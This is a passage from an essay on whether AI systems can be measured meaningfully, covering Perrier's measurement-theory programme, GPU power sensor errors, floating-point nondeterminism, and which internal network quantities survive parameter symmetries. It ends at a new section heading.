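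Charles Richter made a similar bet about earthquakes in 1935. Earlier scales had ranked earthquakes by a mix of effects such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, which were at least as varied as the activities on Michell's list. Richter postulated that, after correcting for distance and other influences, a single magnitude determined the size of the trace on a particular kind of seismometer. This led to two testable predictions. Instruments in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and the ratio between the sizes of two earthquakes' traces should be the same at every distance. Later work found problems with the magnitude scales and led to better ones.

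Psychology has a few programmes like Richter's. The Lexile system for measuring reading ability calculates a text's difficulty in advance from its average sentence length and the rarity of its words. Researchers can then check whether easy and hard texts give the same estimate of a student's ability, and whether the ratio between two students' odds of success stays the same at every difficulty. Larroulet Philippi doesn't claim that Lexile has succeeded, and accepts that most psychometric work doesn't attempt anything similar. If psychologists never work on their bet, the defence fails and there is little reason for optimism about measuring minds.

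Many uses of tests don't require the attribute being tested to be quantitative. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom note in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that decisions based on tests are often yes or no, or use only a few broad levels. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may be a decision of this kind. It still requires models to be ordered, though, which raises the same problem as the elderly people's capacities. If one model writes better software and another knows more chemistry, and ability is just the set of tasks a model can do, there may be no fact about which is more able.

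Copying and resetting a model doesn't answer the quantity objection, because a thousand copies have the same kind of ability as one. It would help a researcher following Richter, who would have to specify in advance how much harder each extra step makes a problem, then check whether short and long problems give the same estimate of the model's ability. Because the model forgets every attempt, the check might take an afternoon. The researcher would still need a theory of difficulty, which is the hard part.

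## What has been proposed for AI, and how far do physical standards reach?

Psychologists argued for more than a century about one kind of attribute, but an AI system has several kinds, including voltages, running times, stored numbers and abilities. Some researchers want a theory of measurement that covers all of them. An early step came from the US standards institute NIST. *Theoretical Constructs and Measurement of Performance and Intelligence in Intelligent Systems* (Reeker, 2001) distinguished surface measurements, which only compare how machines perform, from measurements of theoretical constructs, which would predict how they perform. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a much more explicit programme.

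### Perrier's programme

Perrier complains that researchers test particular models on particular benchmarks, often with their own metrics, so nobody can compare the results. Agreed metrics would solve part of this problem, but a standards body could supply them without a formal theory. The better argument for a formal theory is that engineers have powerful methods for calculating risks but can only apply them to variables whose scale types they know. If an analyst multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity, and severity is only a ranking from 1 to 5, the result is as arbitrary as Ann's and Ben's average essay marks.

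The programme draws on three bodies of theory. The representational theory specifies which relations among AI systems the numbers have to preserve. Measure theory, which is distinct from measurement theory, is the branch of mathematics behind modern probability, and Perrier wants to use it as a common language for states, events and chances. The third body consists of metrology for physical quantities and psychometrics for latent variables such as capability. The theory a researcher needs depends on which part of the system they are studying, so Perrier divides AI systems into five layers.

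| Layer | Examples of what there is to observe | How Perrier expects people to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Circuits, voltages, power supply | Calibrated instruments, traceable to SI units |
| Systems | Operating systems, compilers, scheduling | Delay, throughput, reliability |
| Algorithm or model | Weights, decision rules | Distributions of weights, sizes of training steps |
| Task or behaviour | Answers, labels, recommended decisions | Accuracy, reliability under new conditions |
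| Contextual or emergent | Cooperation between agents, alignment with human values | Inference from many indicators, as in psychometrics |

Perrier also suggests a rule that would apply at every layer. Anyone who makes a measurement claim should declare four things:

- an empirical system ℰ, meaning some objects or events and the relations that people observe among them;
- a numerical system 𝒩, such as the real numbers with their usual order;
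- a map f from ℰ to 𝒩 that preserves the relations, so that a ≽ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b);
- a group 𝒢 of permitted transformations, which are the changes of scale that leave the information in f intact.

(Two formulas in the paper print the inequality the other way round, which would give the more capable system the lower number. The surrounding text makes clear that Perrier wants the order preserved.)

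The rule separates claims that sound alike. The two models answered 80 and 40 questions out of 100 correctly. If ℰ is the record of their answers, then f is a count, 𝒢 contains only the transformation that changes nothing, and "twice as many correct answers" is meaningful. If ℰ is instead a set of models that someone has ranked by capability, with no information beyond the ranking, then 𝒢 contains every strictly increasing function and "twice as capable" is meaningless. Most published scores come without any such declaration. In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, updated in June 2026, Truong and Koyejo complain that leaderboards report scores without specifying the scale.

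However, a researcher who fills in all four items and claims an interval scale has only stated the hypothesis that Michell accuses psychometricians of leaving untested. Perrier is careful about this in places. Perrier gives a capability score from an item response model as an example of an interval scale for AI, but calls it hypothetical, and accepts that capability may have no single order for f to preserve.

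The paper is an extended abstract of a longer work that Perrier promised. The longer work doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### What counts as an observable

Perrier's most formal idea is a definition of an "AI observable". Let Ω be the set of all states an AI system can be in, and let ℱ be a collection of sets of these states, called events, that represent the differences a measurement can detect. An observable is a function φ that gives every state a real number and is measurable in the mathematical sense. This means that for any ordinary set of numbers B, such as all the numbers between 20 and 30, the states whose φ falls in B must form an event in ℱ.

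According to Perrier, requiring observables to be measurable functions can expose ill-defined measurements. A proposed observable that can't be expressed this way has no mathematical foundation, and researchers would have to express vague notions such as "understanding" or "consciousness" as measurable functions before using them to compare systems.

Perrier doesn't work out which functions the condition excludes. A digital machine has finitely many states, and if every set of them counts as an event, the condition excludes no functions at all. A machine with two bits, for example, has the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whatever φ is, the states whose φ falls in B form a set, which is therefore an event, so φ passes. We could define the machine's "understanding" as 7 in state 00, 2 in state 01, 7 in state 10 and 900 in state 11, and this would be a measurable function. The same argument applies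 to a machine with a trillion bits. It even applies to the infinite set of all finite texts, because they can be listed one by one and every set of them can still count as an event. Functions that fail the condition do exist when states vary continuously, as voltages do, but they are exotic constructions that no instrument computes.

The condition rules out functions only when ℱ doesn't contain every set of states. Suppose a customer can see the first bit of the machine but not the second. The customer can't distinguish 00 from 01, or 10 from 11, so the only events are {00, 01}, {10, 11}, the empty set and the set of all four states. A function is then measurable only if it gives 00 and 01 the same number, and 10 and 11 the same number. For a finite machine, the condition requires only that states an observer can't tell apart get the same number. Deciding which states those are is the harder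 task, and the definition doesn't help with it.

Perrier and Bennett (2026) provide a realistic case in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, a later study of programs that give a language model a memory and tools and let it act over many steps. They ask whether an agent's name, role and constraints are present in a way that can affect its next step. Their weak score is the share of time windows in which each is present at some step. Their strong score is the share in which all are present at the same step. If, in a three-step window, the agent's name is present only at the first step, its role only at the second and its constraint only at the third, the window counts towards the weak score but not the strong one. At no step in that window could all three have guided the agent's action.

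Suppose a tester can learn only whether each item was present at some point in the window. This tester can't distinguish that window from one in which all three items were present together, so the strong score isn't a measurable function for the tester, though it is for an engineer who logs every step. Perrier and Bennett don't present their scores as a test of the earlier definition, but they specify which conditions in the program an observer has to detect, which the definition leaves open.

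Even with the right events, measurability doesn't make φ a measure of anything in particular. The numbers 7, 2, 7 and 900 still preserve no relation that anyone has observed. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) defines an index for AI agents as a measurable map that also satisfies several axioms. One axiom requires the index to stay the same when tasks are shuffled within a family. Another requires that an agent's index not fall when its results improve, provided the results are no less even across families of tasks and the agent uses no more resources. These requirements are sensible, but they are rules for designing an index, whereas the axioms for rods are claims about how rods behave, which an experiment could show to be false.

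Perrier's position on this is mixed. Perrier adopts "methodological realism", the hypothesis that AI systems have stable latent attributes, which consistent and predictive results would support. Richter made a similar assumption about earthquakes. But Perrier also writes that what counts is having a procedure for observing the phenomenon repeatedly and rigorously. This is close to the operationism that Stevens used to defend his loudness scale, and it has the weakness that a repeatable procedure can produce the same meaningless number every time.

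### Watts and seconds

Perrier expects established engineering measurement to apply "relatively straightforwardly" at the physical layer. This is true in principle for energy. Electrical power is voltage times current, and an engineer can trace measurements of both to SI standards. Many meters find the current by passing it through a small resistor of known resistance and measuring the voltage across it. This is what Campbell called derived measurement, because the current is calculated from the voltage and resistance using Ohm's law.

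Researchers often measure power with the sensor built into the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. NVIDIA, the leading maker, provides a program called nvidia-smi to read it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the program's readings on more than 70 GPUs. NVIDIA had claimed in its documentation that the readings were accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a chip that draws 700.

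They also found a stranger fault on two of NVIDIA's main data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and the H100, where the sensor sampled the power during only 25% of the running time. When they ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. If a chip draws 400 watts for the first quarter of every tenth of a second and 100 watts for the rest, its average power is 175 watts, but a sensor that samples only the first quarter reports 400. An engineer who calibrated the sensor on a steady load would not notice the problem, because the sampled power would equal the average. The sensor correctly measures the average power during the quarter it samples, but most users want the energy of the whole run, which is a different measurand.

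The external meter in this study was also limited. It recorded voltage and current in 4,096 levels each and was rated to within ±0.1 volts and ±0.5 amperes. At 12 volts and 12.5 amperes, or 150 watts, those ratings allow an error of about 7 watts, or nearly 5%. So at low power, the rating alone doesn't guarantee that the meter was more accurate than the sensor it was checking. Half an ampere matters less at higher currents, and errors within those ratings couldn't have produced a swing from 80 to 200 watts.

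Yang and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that used these readings. Five gave no detailed method, and the other two assumed that the sensor sampled evenly. Using better procedures, Yang's team reduced the error in measured energy by an average of 35% in their test cases. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's sensors also give only about ten new values a second, so researchers have had to make short programs run several orders of magnitude longer to get enough readings. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) extends the checking to AMD's chips by comparing sensors on the chip with others elsewhere in the machine.

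This is how metrology should work. People found the errors because they could compare the sensor with an independent instrument that measured the same quantity, but nobody has such an instrument for reasoning.

Time is easier to measure than energy because engineers can compare a computer's clock with the SI second, but they still have to define the interval. A "training time" of 30 days could mean 30 calendar days, including pauses for repairs, or 30 days of computing. If the computing used 10,000 chips, they could also report it as 300,000 chip-days.

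### Dividing watts by intelligence

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides the power a system uses by its intelligence, defined as a weighted sum of its scores on a list of tasks. If the scores are only ordinal, this ratio has the same fault as Suppes's test scores divided by ages, because the ranking it gives can change when the scores are transformed in a way that keeps their order. Suppose system A draws 200 watts and scores 0.8, and system B draws 100 watts and scores 0.5. A uses 250 watts per unit of intelligence and B uses 200, so B is more efficient. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but A then uses about 313 watts per unit and B uses 400, so A is more efficient.

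Perrier derives a lower limit on this ratio from thermodynamics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose a task needs at least N irreversible operations in a time τ, and inefficient hardware multiplies the cost by a factor F. The power is then

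P = F N kT ln 2 / τ.

Perrier assumes that intelligence I is at most αN, for some constant α. Dividing gives

P / I ≥ F kT ln 2 / (ατ).

The derivation combines standard physics with α, the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. Nobody has measured α, and giving it a value would require first choosing a unit of intelligence. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumed link between intelligence and irreversibility generalises.

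*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) includes a more modest ratio, accuracy per joule. The share of correct answers on a stated set of questions is a relative frequency, so its square can't be substituted for it, and dividing the share by the energy used gives a quantity that another laboratory could check. The ratio is meaningful as a description of accuracy on those questions, but the earlier difficulty returns if it is called a measure of intelligence.

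### From voltages to bits

Physical measurement also applies less directly to an AI system's weights than to the circuits that hold them. In an older family of chips called 5-volt TTL, a circuit treats any input below 0.8 volts as low and any input above 2 volts as high, with no guarantee for voltages in between. The makers guarantee that a circuit's low outputs stay below 0.4 volts and its high outputs above 2.4, so a signal can pick up 0.4 volts of noise on its way to the next circuit and still be read correctly. Each circuit then sends out a clean signal, which is why a computer can copy a number a million times without degrading it. Modern chips use much lower voltages but work on the same principle.

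Reading a bit is therefore classification. The meter that Yang and colleagues used also sorts voltages into classes, but its 4,096 levels are in order and about 0.008 volts apart, so a level still gives the voltage to a known precision. A logic circuit records only which of two bands the voltage was in. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.6 volts become the same bit, and nobody can recover the difference from it. Some circuits use the low voltage for 1, so the labels 0 and 1 are also arbitrary, which puts a bit on a nominal scale.

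The machine turns bits into a weight using a format, which is a convention for reading a row of bits as a number. For example, the sixteen bits 0011111110000000 stand for 1 in BF16 and 1.875 in FP16, two formats common in AI, and for 16,256 when read as a whole number. The sixteen voltages are the same in all three cases, so no voltmeter could determine which number is right. The chain of calibrations that connects a voltage to the SI therefore doesn't extend to the weight. A weight has no unit, and drift in the voltage changes it only if the drift is large enough to flip a bit.

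### Counting operations

Another number from the lower layers is the amount of computing a model needs, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in these formats. Counting seems to give an absolute scale, but only after someone has decided what counts as one operation.

The small unit with two inputs that passed on 0.5 does four operations: two multiplications and two additions. Many chips can multiply and add in a single instruction, so someone who counts instructions gets two. For a large model, the count also depends on which parameters (weights and constants) are included. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion of them for each token. *Intelligence per Watt* uses the smaller figure when comparing energy and speed, and the larger one for storage. With one multiplication and one addition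 per parameter, the smaller figure gives about 26 billion operations for each token. Counting each pair as one operation would give 13 billion, while counting both operations for all the parameters would give 94 billion.

Some of these differences are harmless. Counting a multiplication and an addition as one step halves the total, like switching to a longer unit, and people can convert between totals if they state their convention. Differences between programs are harder to convert. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* mentions two versions of the same common training calculation, one of which does 40% more operations because it recomputes some intermediate results. "The number of operations needed to train this model" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the program. Metrologists would call the spread between programs definitional uncertainty.

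### Rounding

Once the formats are fixed, the weights are exact, but identical weights and an identical prompt often produce different activations because the machine rounds, and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. BF16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Suppose a machine keeps exactly three and computes 1000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from the left, it gets 1004 and rounds to 1000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010.

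This addition, the kind done inside a language model, follows the axioms for rods less closely than rods do. It isn't associative. It also violates positivity, because adding 4 to 1000 leaves 1000, and the Archimedean condition, because the machine could keep adding 4s to 1000 one at a time without ever changing the total.

The errors are tiny, but a language model can amplify them. At temperature zero, when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the program picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

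They ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which for twelve results means that the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. In FP32, which uses twice as many bits, the standard deviation was zero.

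That effect is large partly because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was about one point. The length of its answers still varied a great deal, with an average standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens.

A user who sends the same prompt to the same server twice can also get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

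Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results to the last bit. When a server has few requests, the software splits each long sum among several processors to avoid leaving some idle, then adds up the parts. When it has many requests, each processor can do a whole sum alone. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic if we count everybody's requests as its input, but a user sees only one request and can't know how busy the server is.

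The remedy is to use the same order of addition for every batch size, which made all thousand replies identical. It also slowed the server, and a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers added the same method to their program for running language models. The method works for one type of chip at a time, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results still depend on the chip's design.

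Evaluators could include the number format, the chip and the batch size in the definition of the measurand, just as the definition of a steel rod's length includes a temperature. But a rod expands smoothly with heat, so an engineer can correct a reading taken at the wrong temperature, whereas no formula converts a model's score at batch size 8 into its score at batch size 32. Researchers therefore have to fix the conditions or average over them, and the two methods measure different quantities. A deterministic server gives the same reply every time, but that reply is one of the 80 that the model might have given under a different server load. Yuan and colleagues recommend many random runs with error bars when researchers have the resources, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single run at sampling temperature zero.

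### Reading a weight

None of this affects the weights, which are stored and don't change with the load on the server. Perrier lists reading weight values as direct measurement, along with reading a voltage off a calibrated instrument, but grants that it may be unclear what such readings mean for a model's capabilities.

Reading a voltmeter and copying a weight from a file differ more than the list suggests. A voltmeter reading is an estimate of a circuit's voltage. It has an uncertainty, and someone with a better meter could show that it is wrong. A weight copied from a file is exact, barring copying errors, because it is a setting. It is like the 21 on a thermostat, which isn't a measurement of the room's temperature.

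Perrier's four-part declaration shows the gap. If ℰ is the set of stored numbers, f reads each one off, and the claim that 50 is a hundred times 0.5 is true but concerns only the numbers. If a researcher instead means that the first weight matters more to the model's answers, ℰ is the set of weights ordered by their influence, and f has to preserve that order, which the size of the weights may not do. A weight of 50 on an input that is always zero changes nothing, while a weight of 0.5 on an input that often reaches 2 may decide which token comes next. The researcher could measure influence by changing each weight slightly and recording how much the output changes, but the result would depend on the prompts used.

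## Which numbers inside a neural network keep their meaning when the network is redescribed?

When a researcher changes a weight slightly to see how much it matters, the result depends on more than the prompts. Engineers can rewrite many of the numbers inside a network without changing its output for any input, yet the original and rewritten networks can score differently on this test.

Networks have a counterpart to the uniqueness theorem for length. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry as a group of changes g to a network's parameters θ for which

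f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x,

where f is the function the network computes. If the observations are the network's inputs and outputs, these changes make up the group 𝒢 of permitted transformations in Perrier's declaration. A statement about the network's internal numbers is then meaningful, as a claim about behaviour, only if it survives all of them.

The analogy with rods is imperfect because converting inches to centimetres changes only numbers on paper, while redescribing the network in this way changes the numbers stored in the machine. An engineer trying to compress the file therefore has good reason to treat the two versions of the network as different objects, but a researcher trying to explain its answers still has to find a reason to prefer one version.

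### The unit of a neuron

The simplest redescription is to reorder the units (neurons) in a layer. If an engineer swaps neurons 17 and 203 along with all their weights, every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order, so the network's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. The number 17 is therefore a nominal label.

Rescaling changes the activations themselves. Take the small unit that received 2 and 1 and passed on 0.5. Its fixed function, which turns negative numbers into zero, is called ReLU. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by an outgoing weight of 0.4. Now multiply the incoming weights and the constant by c = 10, and divide the outgoing weight by 10:

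before: ReLU(0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

after: ReLU(5 × 2 − 6 × 1 + 1) × 0.04 = 5 × 0.04 = 0.2

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so the next layer receives 0.2. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activation rises to 5, but the next layer still receives 0.2. This works for every input, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. Each neuron can have its own c, so each has its own ratio scale with an arbitrary unit. A neuron that is twice as active on one prompt as on another remains so after rescaling, but rescaling can change which of two neurons is more active.

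The influence test fails for the same reason. Raising the first incoming weight by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the activation in both versions. This adds 0.008 to the next layer's input in the original but only 0.0008 in the rescaled version, so the same weight looks ten times less influential. Raising the weight by 1% instead adds 0.004 to the next layer's input in both versions. A researcher who wants to compare weights by their influence should therefore change them by equal percentages, not equal amounts.

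### What each architecture allows

Not every network allows rescaling. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, doesn't give ten times the output for ten times the input, so the unit of a GELU neuron is fixed. Tanh, an S-shaped function, allows only a change of sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two sums, the "gate" and the "up" value. It passes the gate through a smooth function called SiLU and multiplies the result by the up value. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that the up weights can be rescaled if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor, but the gate can't be, because scaling SiLU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. The factor for the up weights can be negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's activation, so both the unit and the sign of a SwiGLU neuron are arbitrary.

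Attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, can be rescaled in a similar way. Each attention head multiplies a "query" vector from one token by a "key" vector from another to decide how much information to move. Multiplying the queries by c and dividing the keys by c leaves the product unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the gradients, which give the effect of small changes in the weights, scale in opposite directions for queries and keys, so rescaling may change a ranking of heads by gradient size. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds that these rescalings remain exact in a modern design where several heads share keys and values, provided each group of heads uses a single factor.

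The head then takes a weighted average of "value" vectors and multiplies it by a matrix. Since both steps are linear, a matching change to the matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate the values in each head. It can't rotate queries and keys as freely, because the usual method of marking a token's position already rotates their coordinates in pairs.

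The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Models normalise this list before each layer reads it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root mean square, a quantity proportional to its length as a vector. Rotation doesn't change length, so, as *ARO* (2026) explains, an engineer can rotate the whole stream and the surrounding weights together without affecting the output.

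Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are kept separate and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that leave the network's computation unchanged are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Merging the gains into the next layer's weights allows the other rotations and reflections again. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so all the signs have to flip together.

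| Part of the network | Changes that leave behaviour the same |
|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reorder neurons; multiply each by its own positive number |
| Tanh layer | Reorder neurons; flip the sign of any of them |
| GELU layer | Reorder neurons |
| SwiGLU layer | Reorder neurons; multiply each by its own non-zero number |
| Values in one attention head | Any invertible linear change |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Reorder coordinates; flip all signs together |
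| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains separate | Reorder coordinates; flip any signs |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains merged | Any rotation or reflection |

Sweeney applied random changes of the permitted kind to seven models, and the scores the models convert into token probabilities changed by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by more than 100. In four language models, Sweeney listed the ten residual coordinates that contributed most to an output. After relabelling, none of the ten index numbers matched the original list, but all ten matched once Sweeney translated them back.

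Ignoring the signs can make an adapter, a small set of weight changes, useless when it is moved to a relabelled copy of a model. Sweeney tested this with an adapter that had raised a model's accuracy at judging film reviews from 52.5% to 94.5%. On the relabelled copy, accuracy was 94.4% when both the order and signs were corrected, but 52.3% when only the order was corrected, which is no better than without the adapter.

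### Sorting the usual quantities

Researchers who study activations often report the same few quantities. The table shows which changes preserve each one's meaning, assuming that labels move with their coordinates and that the rescaling factors are positive.

| Quantity | Reordering | Rescaling each coordinate | Rotation | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | Yes | No | No | No |
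| Activation divided by its own spread | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distance between two hidden vectors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cosine similarity of two hidden vectors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Best accuracy of an unregularised linear probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The spread is the standard deviation of the activation over a set of prompts. If it is 0.25 for the small unit, the activation of 0.5 is 2 spreads. After rescaling, the activation is 5 and the spread is 2.5, so the ratio is still 2. A different set of prompts could give a different ratio.

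Distance and cosine similarity have the same entries, but cosine similarity is safer. If an engineer doubles everything that goes into a normalised residual stream, the normalisation divides the factor out. Before that step, all the distances between residual vectors have doubled, while the cosines are unchanged.

A linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, can give the same output under every redescription in the table because its weights can compensate. For example, a weight of 2 on an activation of 0.5 gives the same product as a weight of 0.2 on an activation of 5. This holds only for an unregularised probe, one trained without a penalty on large weights. The usual penalty on squared weights would be 4 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second, so training may produce probes with different outputs for two networks that behave identically.

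### Angles

Cosine similarity is probably the most popular measure of how alike two hidden vectors are. It is the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), each of length √10, and the cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If we triple the second coordinate instead, the cosine is −0.8.

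Whether the angle between two activation vectors keeps its meaning depends on where in the network the researcher reads them. In the residual stream, changes that leave the model's outputs the same also preserve angles. Just after the normalization gains, though, an engineer can triple one gain and divide the weights that multiply its output by three without changing the model's answers. Rescaling of this kind can make the same pair of prompts look similar, unrelated or opposite.

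In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied simple linear models that recommend films or products by giving each item a vector. With one training method, rescaling the vectors' coordinates left every recommendation unchanged, yet one such rescaling gave every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. Another method ruled out such rescaling, but the similarities then depended on the penalty that the engineers had chosen.

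In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to define angles between concepts in a language model. The model's final step multiplies its last hidden vector by a vector for each token, and these products determine the probabilities. Any invertible linear change to the hidden vector, with the inverse change to the token vectors, keeps the products the same but can alter the angles, so the angles can't be determined from the probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore chose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Whether a word is French or English and whether it refers to a man or a woman would be two such concepts.

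With some further assumptions, their inner product of two token vectors is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the two coordinates in the example above are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Tripling the first raises its variance to 9, so the inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, and the right angle is back. The method extends dividing an activation by its own spread to many dimensions at once. It gives the same answer after any linear change, but independent concepts come out at right angles because Park and colleagues required it. This is a convention, as addition is for length, and it needs the same kind of justification.

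*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a network's hidden vectors can vary without such a convention. In networks with one hidden layer, the researchers rescaled neurons, duplicated them, and added groups of neurons whose effects on the output cancel. They compared networks by the pattern of similarities among their hidden vectors for different inputs. These patterns could be almost uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions.

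The freedom grows with the number of neurons. If the ReLU network is wide enough and the test inputs are few compared with the number of coordinates in each, a researcher can make the network's pattern correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any other pattern, including one from brain recordings, without changing what the network does. A resemblance between a network's pattern and a brain's is therefore not enough to show that the two compute the same thing.

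Trained language models don't differ from one another as much as this freedom allows, but comparisons between them still depend on the choice of measure. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models by how far they agree on which sentences are close together. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 for each sentence's nearest neighbours. They checked some conclusions with two other methods, one that ignores rotations and reflections and one that ignores any linear change.

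Their main measure of closeness is the Pearson correlation between two hidden vectors. It subtracts each vector's average first, so flipping a coordinate's sign in both vectors can change the result, even though RMSNorm models allow such flips. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 2) have a correlation of −1, and flipping the sign of the first coordinate in both changes it to +1. The effect should be much smaller when vectors have thousands of coordinates that average nearly zero, but ordinary cosine similarity would avoid it altogether.

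### Features that depend on the dictionary

Many researchers have abandoned a network's original coordinates and looked for better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If every good dictionary contained the same basic features, those features would be natural units of analysis.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a larger dictionary adds features missing from a smaller one, but that its features aren't necessarily more basic. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. When they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, many split into parts. A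 feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

These autoencoders also depend on the choice of units. Training usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, so if an engineer multiplies one coordinate by 10, errors in it count a hundred times as much. A dictionary trained on the rescaled activations may contain different features, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that rare features can even disappear when someone rephrases a sentence.

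### Order laid out along a line

Networks sometimes arrange hidden vectors in a way that looks like a measuring scale. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small one-layer models on a hidden ranking of 10, 15 or 20 items. Training included only comparisons between neighbours, such as the fourth and fifth items. Singh then tested the models on all the more distant pairs.

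When a model's accuracy on those pairs peaked during training, the vectors for the items lay roughly along a line in order of rank. With 15 items, position along the line correlated with rank at 0.96. The model also chose its answers by wider margins when the items were further apart, much as people and animals find distant comparisons easier. Both the line and the accuracy deteriorated with further training.

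Positions on a line hold up unusually well when a network is redescribed. If points lie exactly on a straight line, any invertible linear change moves them to another straight line and preserves the ratios of the gaps between them. For example, if the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C, it stays twice as large. By the uniqueness test, these positions form an interval scale.

But the training data contained only an order, so the gaps can't represent distances between the items. Singh proves that if the model must separate neighbours by at least a fixed margin, and training otherwise keeps the vectors as short as possible, the gaps are equal. The equal spacing comes from the penalty on long vectors, just as the midpoints in Rizza's ranking of coffee, water and tea came from the recipe. The real models also stretched the gaps at the two ends. Singh suggests this happens because the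 end items appear in fewer comparisons, but the proof takes this into account and still gives equal gaps.

Singh found weaker traces of order in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The correlation between rank and position along one of the main directions of variation was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. Singh attributes the lower figure to the calendar being a cycle. The 0.41 correlation may also be chance, since twelve unrelated pairs of numbers have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. Singh didn't alter the positions to see whether the model's answers changed, and describes all the results as correlational.

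### Does training choose the neurons?

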